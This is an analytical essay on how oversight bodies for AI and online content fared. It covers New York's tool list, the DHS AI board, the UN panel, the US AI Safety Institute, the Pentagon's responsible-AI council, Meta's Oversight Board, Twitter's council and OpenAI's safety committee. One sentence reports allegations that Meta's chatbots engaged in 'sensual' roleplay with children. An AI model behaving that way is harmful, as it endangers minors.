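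New York City published its list for 2025 in March 2026. According to the Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35* (2026), a record number of agencies disclosed a record number of tools. It is harder to tell how complete the list is. In citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024), a transcript of a Council hearing, the city official Alex Foard says agencies had complied fully for four years. A council member then asked why reports no longer gave the number of tools agencies had identified alongside the number they reported. Foard said this changed because the work had moved to the new office. Without the number identified, outsiders can't tell how many of those tools went unreported, and full compliance may mean only that every agency filed its return.

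Still, New Yorkers now have a public list, which even the task force's members couldn't get in 2018. The Council required the list by statute, and that requirement is still in force. The mayor created the officer's post by executive order, and his successor abolished it.

### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board also depended on an executive order. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Joe Biden told the department to create the board. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced 22 members in April 2024. They were to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports.

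Thirteen of the members ran companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, as well as the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Three held public office: the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the director of the White House's science office. The other six came from universities, research institutes and civil society groups. Among them were Maya Wiley, who had been a member of New York's task force, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had spoken as an expert at one of its forums.

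Campaigners and academics had outnumbered officials in New York but could not get agencies to cooperate. The department's board included people who could order their own companies to follow its advice immediately. However, these members were also advising on how those companies should behave, and with 13 of the 22 seats, they could have outvoted everyone else.

The board produced one major piece of work, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which it developed with the department. The department published the voluntary framework in November 2024. It divides responsibility for safety among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, developers should, for example, test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments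 of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure. Operators should keep humans involved in important decisions and be open about their use of AI.

The framework came out nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of its advisory committees. In his memo, Huffman gave misuse of resources as a reason. The terminations included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

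Since the memo covered every committee, it is poor evidence of what the new administration thought of the AI board's advice. The board had lasted less than nine months, and after publishing the framework its members had only about two months to find out whether anyone was using it. More independent members or real powers would not have protected the board from the memo. Only a separate legal basis could have done so, and even that would not have forced the department to consult the board.

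### The UN's advisory body and the panel that followed

The United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI was meant to be temporary. Secretary-General António Guterres launched it in October 2023 with 39 members, who served in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digital affairs, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. As planned, the body delivered an interim report by the end of 2023 and a final one in time for a UN summit in September 2024.

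The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, argued that existing efforts to govern AI left out most of the world. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives outside the UN. The report made seven recommendations, the first of which was an independent scientific panel. The others included a global fund for AI, an exchange for technical standards and an AI office in the UN's secretariat.

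Governments took up that idea three days after the final report came out. On 22 September 2024, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The resolution closely matches the advisory body's advice, providing for a panel of experts from many fields who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on AI's opportunities and risks. The dialogue meets once a year, though the advisory body had wanted two meetings.

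The advisory body described the new institution before governments created it, which is stronger evidence of influence than the order of events alone. But the idea was older than the advisory body, as researchers and governments had talked for years about an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. The first draft of the compact, from April 2024, also included a scientific panel, five months before the advisory body's final report. The interim report had already called for regular scientific assessments, so the diplomats may have taken the idea from it or from the older discussion. The advisory body most likely strengthened a proposal that already had supporters.

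The advisory body completed its task, and governments followed one of its recommendations by creating the panel, a longer-lasting institution. The panel is a good example of how advice can outlast the body that gave it. Because it was not a response to a failure, it does not show whether designers of new bodies learn from the collapse of earlier ones.

Guterres had appointed the advisory body's members himself, but the panel's members needed the General Assembly's approval. The resolution provided for an open call for candidates, allowed no more than two members from any one country or employer, and required members to disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied. Guterres proposed 40 of them, including two American academics, and in February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American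 diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The vote gave the panel's members a better claim to input legitimacy than Guterres's appointees had, since governments from every region had approved them. It also recorded the opposition of the country with the most powerful AI companies before the panel began work. The panel cannot compel those companies to share information. The resolution limits it to non-military AI and to assessing existing research, and calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the report can describe risks and options but must leave the choice to governments. The first report was due at the dialogue's opening session, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026.

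### A safety institute with three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Unlike the advisory bodies, the institute was meant to test advanced AI models and write guidelines for making them safe. Companies cooperated voluntarily, and the institute could not stop them from releasing models.

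The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but changed its purpose. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name fits an executive order of 29 September that promotes "Super Intelligence" as the government's term for AI. NASA has also been revising its public material because of the order, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page the agency updated in November 2026.

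The centre has had trouble keeping its leaders since its change of name. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

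The centre has also stopped publishing its research on how safely particular AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the missing directors and publications.

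Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan experts to do this work. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, and advisers achieve little if nobody in government listens to them. But as long as the centre's reports stay private, outsiders cannot check whether political pressure has changed them.

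Congress was asking about the silence months before the new reporting line came to light, so the silence probably did not start with that change. A shortage of staff or the changes of director could also explain it. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the voluntary safety pact it signed with AI companies in September, which later included outside auditors. The centre would be an obvious candidate to monitor the pact if it had enough staff.

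### A council that stopped meeting

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Since May 2021, its Responsible AI Working Council has brought together officials from the armed services and other parts of the department to put the principles into practice. The council is an internal coordinating group with no outside members. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

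Few people outside the Pentagon would have known this without the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026) examined how the department carries out its promises on responsible AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises the report's findings on the council. Officials told the auditors that other priorities had taken precedence, including work on a generative AI toolkit.

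Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the lapse they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had trouble coordinating its share of the department's plan for responsible AI. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and found it hard to learn what others had already tried. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were incomplete. The council's absence should not be blamed for all of these, since the same office was also short of staff.

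The council has no charter or other document setting its members' roles and responsibilities or how often they should meet, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again". A charter requiring quarterly meetings would not have guaranteed them, but officials would have had to break a written rule to skip one. Unlike the council, ATEAC had a schedule but never met. Google announced ATEAC's end, while the council's lapse was not reported until more than a year after it had ended.

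Meanwhile, the office in charge of the council was losing standing. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who used to report to the deputy secretary of defence. In August 2025, the month the council resumed its meetings, the department moved that officer one level down, under its head of research and engineering. The department had authorised ten posts for responsible AI in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that only three of the ten were filled by February 2026.

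The amount of AI to oversee has grown. The department had 378 uses of AI on record in February 2026, and GAO's examples include Maven, the drone imagery project that Google employees protested in 2018. A January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and directed the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The official meaning of "responsible AI" now includes this freedom from suppliers' restrictions, so the policy the council coordinates has changed in meaning since 2021.

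GAO surveyed ten other parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and found that nine had set up their own oversight bodies in written guidance, or taken steps to do so, without waiting for the council. The survey covered only one use of AI in each part, so it cannot show how well these bodies work. These bodies could keep some oversight going if the council lapsed again, though the Air Force's difficulties suggest that they would repeat one another's work.

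GAO recommended that the council get a charter and that the department deal with its staffing needs, and the department agreed to both in an email. The charter is the easier of the two, since officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the seven empty posts while the office was still reorganising.

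## Meta's Oversight Board and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Meta's Oversight Board has the written rules that the Pentagon's council lacks. It also has a separate trust and binding power over individual posts. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which ran from 2016 to 2022, had no such trust and could only advise.

Both bodies dealt with what people post online, and neither was set up to oversee AI development. In its current bylaws, the Oversight Board (2025) says its purpose is to protect freedom of expression by deciding on "important pieces of content" and advising on Meta's content policies. The board is still worth comparing with AI advisory bodies because it has things that critics wanted for Google's ATEAC, such as real authority and a company that must respond publicly to its advice.

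### From proposal to charter

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018. The company was facing criticism over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders obtained personal data from millions of accounts, and over hate speech on its platform during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. According to the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company accepted that executives should not make such important decisions alone.

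Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, followed the board's creation. Her study *The Facebook Oversight Board* describes the company's Community Standards as semipublic rules that had grown into a body of "laws" for more than two billion people. The board would be something like a court for those laws. *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (Klonick, 2021) describes one of the meetings Facebook held to get advice on the board's design. In May 2019, 43 lawyers, academics and media experts met in the basement of a New York hotel. All of them had signed nondisclosure agreements.

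The consultation changed at least one important rule. People worried that Facebook could remove board members it disliked. Facebook (2019) explained that the final charter therefore gave this power to the trustees, who may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Schuett and colleagues recommended the same protection for AI ethics boards four years later.

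Only the timing suggests that ATEAC influenced the Oversight Board's charter. Google cancelled ATEAC a month before the New York meeting, so Facebook's designers could have learned from its failure, but they had announced their own board the year before. Facebook credited the removal rule to its consultation, and the board's five-year review traces the board to scandals at Facebook. Neither explanation mentions a failed council.

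### Members, money and powers

The September 2019 charter provided for up to 40 part-time members, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019). Under the process described in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company would choose a small first group, who would help it find more members. The board would then lead the selection of later members, and the trust would formally appoint them. The board had 20 members in July 2026, half the original maximum (Oversight Board, 2026).

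The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. The trust has no role in choosing who runs Meta, unlike Anthropic's trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

The board's powers depend on what kind of document it issues:

| What the board issues | How it starts | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling on a post | A user appeals, or Meta refers the case | Carry it out, unless that could break the law |
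| A recommendation attached to a ruling | The board adds it | Reply in public within 60 days |
| A policy advisory opinion | Meta asks for one | Reply in public |

The board can also ask Meta to apply a ruling to copies of the same post, and Meta does so as far as technically and operationally feasible. Even so, a ruling affects very little of what people publish. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame and one of the board's co-chairs, told Platformer for *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" to treat single rulings as very meaningful. He thinks a case matters when the board can link it to a wider problem. But the board can address wider problems only through non-binding recommendations.

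*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that even the rulings "technically bind no one", because the board has no legal authority and exists only as long as Meta wants it to. This is a fair warning about what would happen if Meta stopped cooperating. By the board's account, though, Meta has so far kept its promises to carry out the rulings and respond to the recommendations.

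### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it was replacing its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users. It also relaxed the hate speech rules that protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts, which it would now remove only if users reported them.

Meta did not involve the board in its decision to relax its hate speech rules. *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor and then a co-chair of the board, as saying the change "came as a surprise to us". Speaking for himself, he added that it looked like "buckling to political pressure", since Donald Trump was about to take office.

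The co-chairs' first public response was much friendlier. In *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, Aswad, McConnell and colleagues welcomed the new approach to fact-checking and looked forward to helping shape it. They then had to add a note saying that Meta had announced other changes that morning and that the board would review them. The note suggests they wrote the statement before they knew how much Meta was changing.

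Meta does not appear to have broken any rule. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*, the board can write a policy advisory opinion only when Meta requests one. The board also could not easily take up fact-checking through its ordinary cases, because users could not appeal to it about that programme. Axon, by contrast, had promised to consult its ethics board on risky technology, so the members who resigned in 2022 could point to a broken commitment.

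Dozens of civil society groups called on the Oversight Board's members to resign as well. Carozza answered that if they all left, the only losers would be Meta's users, especially vulnerable people. He also had a practical reason to stay, since the board had four open cases on hate speech and had delayed its decisions to question Meta about the new rules. Resigning would have meant giving up those cases, whereas Axon's board had no ruling left to make.

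Later in 2025 Meta asked the board for an opinion on whether and how to extend the user-written notes outside the United States. The board had not been able to review the programme before its American launch.

### One case from appeal to reply

Users who object to one of Meta's decisions must first go through the company's own appeals. They can then turn to the Oversight Board, which selects a small number of cases. One such dispute was over two videos about transgender people, both of which Meta had left up.

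The board published its decision on 23 April 2025, together with rulings in other cases. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* presents these eleven rulings as the first to take account of the January changes. Some members thought international human rights law required Meta to remove the videos, which misgendered specific people and in one case involved a child's safety. But the board upheld Meta's decisions, so the binding part of the ruling did not require Meta to do anything new.

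One recommendation concerned the January changes. Another was that Meta delete the word "transgenderism" from its hate speech policy, because rules must use neutral language for people to accept them as legitimate.

Meta's formal reply, *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, states that the company had assessed the risks of the January changes beforehand. It marks the request to delete the word "transgenderism" as "Assessing Feasibility". Since deleting a word is not technically difficult, Meta was presumably deciding whether it wanted to. Engadget took this as a refusal in *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*, because Meta had not committed to any substantive change. Meta had still not removed the word in March 2026.

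Meta did everything the charter required in this case. It complied with the ruling, which was in Meta's favor, and published a reply.

### How many recommendations Meta follows

The board has published more than 200 decisions since January 2021. How much of its advice Meta has followed is harder to determine because the counts use different definitions. The board has published three counts, in its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, in its five-year review, and on its homepage, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Meta's count is in Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

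| Count | Recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The board's annual report for 2024 | 317 | 74% implemented, in progress, or work that Meta reports already doing |
| The board's five-year review, December 2025 | More than 300 | 75% implemented |
| The board's homepage, autumn 2026 | More than 250 | 60% implemented or in progress |
| Meta's report, March 2026 | 326 by the end of 2025 | Meta has responded to all of them |

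The board's two highest figures are so close that the five-year review probably uses the annual report's broad definition and calls all of it implementation. That definition overstates the board's influence because it includes work in progress, which may never be finished, and things Meta was already doing, which the board cannot have caused. The homepage seems to show an old count. Meta's figure of 326 is only a count of replies, including refusals.

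The board's data team checks some of this itself by asking Meta for proof, and it publishes its own assessment of each recommendation. But Meta can formally carry out a recommendation without fixing the original problem. After the Brazilian election of 2022, the board told Meta to develop a framework for judging its own work during elections and to report on it publicly. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had an eight-part framework. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked.

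### Changed rules and a narrow scope

The best evidence for the board is the specific rules that Meta changed on its advice. During the Iranian protests of 2022, Meta was removing posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei" but was used by protesters to mean "down with Khamenei". The board argued that this was political speech, and Meta agreed. Instagram posts containing the phrase then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

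The board also examined how Meta treated "shaheed", an Arabic word that roughly means "martyr". Meta had removed more content because of this word than any other, because it assumed that anyone who used it near a banned person's name was praising that person. After Meta accepted most of the board's advice, the number of daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The board's staff made this comparison, and news events could have affected it, but some increase would be expected once a company stops deleting a word, because people post it more or more of their posts stay up.

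Other changes affected many more people. Meta now tells users which rule it thinks they have broken. Since early 2025, people who commit a first, less serious violation can take a short lesson instead of a penalty, and nearly three million started one within three months. The board also made 32 recommendations about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review, during which harmful posts stayed online for days. Meta reported that for 90% of the cases in the queue, the time to a decision fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

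Critics reply that the board works on too small a part of Meta. Platformer's retrospective lists reports from 2025 that the company let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, suppressed research on child safety, and expected to earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and banned goods. Meta disputes much of this, and the board did not comment on any of it. Most of these matters concern products, research and advertising, and would be hard to address through an appeal about a post.

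Klonick thinks money partly explains the silence. She told Platformer that some members see the job as "a very nice paycheck", which makes them less willing to push back. She reluctantly gave the board a C. But she also said that before the board existed, campaigners and governments had to know someone at Facebook to get a hearing, and now they have a public place to make their case. Carozza says the board does the most good outside the United States, often in cases that American newspapers would never cover. Platformer's explanation is that Meta's leaders care least about those places.

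Both sides have good evidence because they judge the board by different standards. The board has corrected mistakes and bad rules that Meta had little reason to defend, but it has not stopped Meta from doing something its chief executive had decided to do. The clearest test of that came in January 2025. A safety board at an AI company would face the same kind of decision whenever it wanted to delay a profitable release.

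Carozza has said that comparing the board to a court "has constrained us", since judges do not comment on matters that nobody has brought before them. The board acted much less like a court in October 2026, when its co-chairs issued a statement without waiting for an appeal. They criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The board's formal scope has also grown, though only as far as Meta agreed. In 2026 it began to review bans on whole accounts, and MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the board found "serious questions" about whether users got due process.

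### AI-generated posts and chatbots

The board dealt with AI through the posts it reviewed. In several cases, including one about an altered video of President Joe Biden, it recommended labels for content made or changed with AI, and Meta began adding them. Over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on about 2% of the items on Facebook and 4% on Instagram.

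In the second half of 2025 the board decided its first case about a celebrity endorsement manipulated with AI. Two more AI decisions followed in September 2026. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The other decision concerned AI images of private individuals. According to MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026), the board used the two decisions to criticise Meta for failing to protect refugees and women from deepfake harassment.

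The board has also started to write about AI systems. It has published an assessment of whether large language models stifle political speech. In *Governing Chatbots for 13* (2026), it asked for public comments on how companies should govern chatbots for teenagers, five months after Platformer criticised its silence on that subject. This research is the closest the board has come to overseeing AI, but it is guidance for the industry. The board's binding power still covers only Meta's decisions about what its users publish, not how any company trains or releases a model.

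### Funding until 2028

The board would like AI companies to use its services. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an Engadget report that this would require changes to the board's legal documents, and that Meta had not moved forward with them. The board therefore needs Meta's help to become less dependent on the company. No other social media company has joined the board, although its founders hoped that some would.

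In 2024 Meta promised the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the board's operations through 2028, but he did not give the amount. Engadget reported that the amount was smaller than before and that Meta had transferred only half of the money for 2028.

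Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, from the same spring, is bleaker. Its anonymous sources said Meta had told members that it might stop funding the board after 2028. The company had already cut funding significantly for 2026 and signalled more cuts for the next two years, and the staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body that would do similar work for other companies.

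These accounts are compatible, since Meta could pay for the board through 2028 and also plan to stop then. Its reasons for having the board may have weakened. Klonick said that around 2020, when technology companies felt more vulnerable to American regulators, Mark Zuckerberg thought having the board was both right and in his interest. Meta also wants to save money for its AI data centres and is handing more moderation to automated systems.

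### Twitter's council

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to advise it on hate speech, child exploitation, suicide, self-harm and other problems. Ortutay (2022), of the Associated Press, reports that the council had around 100 independent organisations as members, many of them concerned with civil and human rights. It was a much broader group than ATEAC.

Elon Musk, who had hosted the 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety board, bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December, three members of the council resigned publicly, saying that users were becoming less safe under his ownership. Four days later, Twitter emailed the remaining members to say it was dissolving the council. They had been due to meet company representatives that evening.

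The resignations may have hastened the council's end, but Musk was already changing how Twitter moderated content, and a council of campaigners was likely to object. In their *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), former members condemned both those changes and the dissolution. They also accused Twitter's leaders of spreading disinformation about the council, and explained that it had never ruled on particular posts or accounts. Members of an advisory body can evidently be blamed for company decisions they had no control over.

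Twitter promised in the email to keep talking to its partners through "bilateral or small group meetings" and "regional contacts". The Committee to Protect Journalists (2022), a long-standing member, was deeply concerned about losing an established way to reduce harm to users. Google had turned to similar informal consultation after ATEAC. Informal consultation suits a company because it can choose whom to meet and when, but it leaves critics without a group in which they can compare what the company has told each of them.

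Meta could not end the Oversight Board by email, as Twitter did with its Trust and Safety Council. The trust would still have money to pay the board's members, who could keep publishing their views. But the members rely on Meta to answer their questions and carry out their rulings, so without its cooperation they would soon have much the same role as any other group of outside critics.

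## OpenAI's board crisis and its Safety and Security Committee

The directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had much more power than Meta's Oversight Board, most of whose recommendations Meta can disregard. OpenAI's directors governed the organisation and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him on 17 November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back.

OpenAI has since given responsibility for safety to a small committee of directors. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made that committee part of their terms for letting the company restructure. The committee can halt a model's release, but OpenAI has never disclosed whether the committee has done so.

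### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

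The board had six members that November. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority took four votes, so the outsiders needed an insider's vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

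### Five days in November 2023

The four directors dismissed Altman on a Friday and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

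On Saturday a senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's safety practices, which left employees without an obvious reason to support it. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and he came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

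Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director, and accept an investigation into what had happened. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor joined as chairman and the economist Larry Summers as a director. Microsoft later joined as a non-voting observer.

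OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, who could do the same work at Microsoft. The directors therefore risked being left in control of an almost empty company, even though nobody had overruled them or shown that they had exceeded their authority. A better explanation might have won them some support, but Microsoft's offer and the employees' interest in the share sale would have remained.

### The directors' reasons and the outside review

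Toner gave her fullest account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's release in advance, and that the directors learned of it from Twitter. She also said that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to Toner, he tried to get her off the board after she published a paper he disliked, and in October 2023 two executives told the directors about their own bad experiences with him.

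In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He also thought the board had rushed the dismissal because it was inexperienced.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new directors, reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman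 rejoined the board when the summary came out.

The summary and Toner's account conflict less than they appear to. Toner complained that directors who depended on the chief executive for information could not tell how safely he was running the company, not that a particular product was dangerous. That could be true even though the reviewers found no safety dispute behind the dismissal. Outsiders cannot determine how serious the inaccuracies were because the full review remains private.

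Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure. This links a crisis to a later design more strongly than any report of a similar collapse at Google does. However, OpenAI at first proposed that the nonprofit no longer oversee the business at all, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

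### A committee with the chief executive on it

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. It is a board committee, although at first it also included several of the company's technical and policy staff. It could only make recommendations, and it began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices.

Altman therefore had a seat on the body that was reviewing his management. The review led OpenAI to change this. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, the company said the committee would become an independent body for board oversight, chaired by Zico Kolter. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board a month earlier. TIME lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment.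 Altman, Taylor and the company's staff left the committee.

D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and later sat on the committee, so membership clearly carried over, but his presence does not show that he shaped the committee's rules. OpenAI attributed the new structure to the 90-day review, and only the timing connects that structure to the events of November 2023.

Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, describes the committee as moving from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches. The original wording, as quoted by Newsio (2024), is less definite. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", and the authority to delay a release came in the same phrase, so it was unclear whether the committee's four directors could stop a model that the rest of the board wanted to release.

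The committee had by then looked at the safety criteria and test results for o1, a model that OpenAI released as a preview that month. OpenAI did not say whether the members had asked for any changes.

OpenAI's safety teams are staff units that test models, develop safeguards and report to management, though newspapers sometimes describe them as oversight bodies too. OpenAI dissolved one such team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in the month it formed the committee. In August 2026 it dissolved another, the Preparedness team, and gave its work on catastrophic risks to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Neither decision took any formal power from the committee, but its members rely on staff for evidence, and a reorganisation can make that evidence better or worse.

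### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware with charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta of California. After they intervened, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight.

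Under the October 2025 deal, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A shareholder who sued over a delayed release would therefore have a much weaker case than at an ordinary company.

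The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) describes the committee's position most fully. The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when the model's measured risks fall within OpenAI's own limits. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. These terms are much clearer than those in the 2024 announcement, and they describe the power as the committee's own.

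Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements mostly confirmed authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025). He described that authority as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Both attorneys general's documents use the stronger word "require", though Kolter may just have been speaking loosely.

The agreements also cover access to information, the subject of Toner's complaint. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the company's directors receive on safety. This would not have helped in 2022, when the directors themselves did not know that ChatGPT was coming out. A separate provision, which could help more, requires the company to give the Foundation free access to the research, models and employees it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree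 about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have a right to request information, but the company can sometimes refuse.

### How hard the committee is to abolish

California's agreement makes it difficult for OpenAI to weaken the committee unnoticed, but it gives the attorney general less control over changes that OpenAI makes openly.

| What OpenAI might do | What the California agreement requires |
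|---|---|
| Make a material change to the committee's authority | Tell the attorney general in advance, with no set notice period |
| Make a material change to the contract that gives the committee its approval right | Send the change to the attorney general promptly |
| Change the company's mission or who controls it | Give at least 21 days' written notice with all the important facts |
| Remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors | Give the same 21 days' notice |
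| End the agreement | Get the attorney general's written consent |

The attorney general does not have to approve a change to the committee's authority, and the 21-day rule does not cover it. But the agreement states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. If the Foundation abolished the committee without replacing it, the attorney general could argue in a San Francisco court that OpenAI had broken this commitment. OpenAI could answer that the notice provision implies changes are allowed. Reducing the committee's powers would be harder to challenge than abolishing it.

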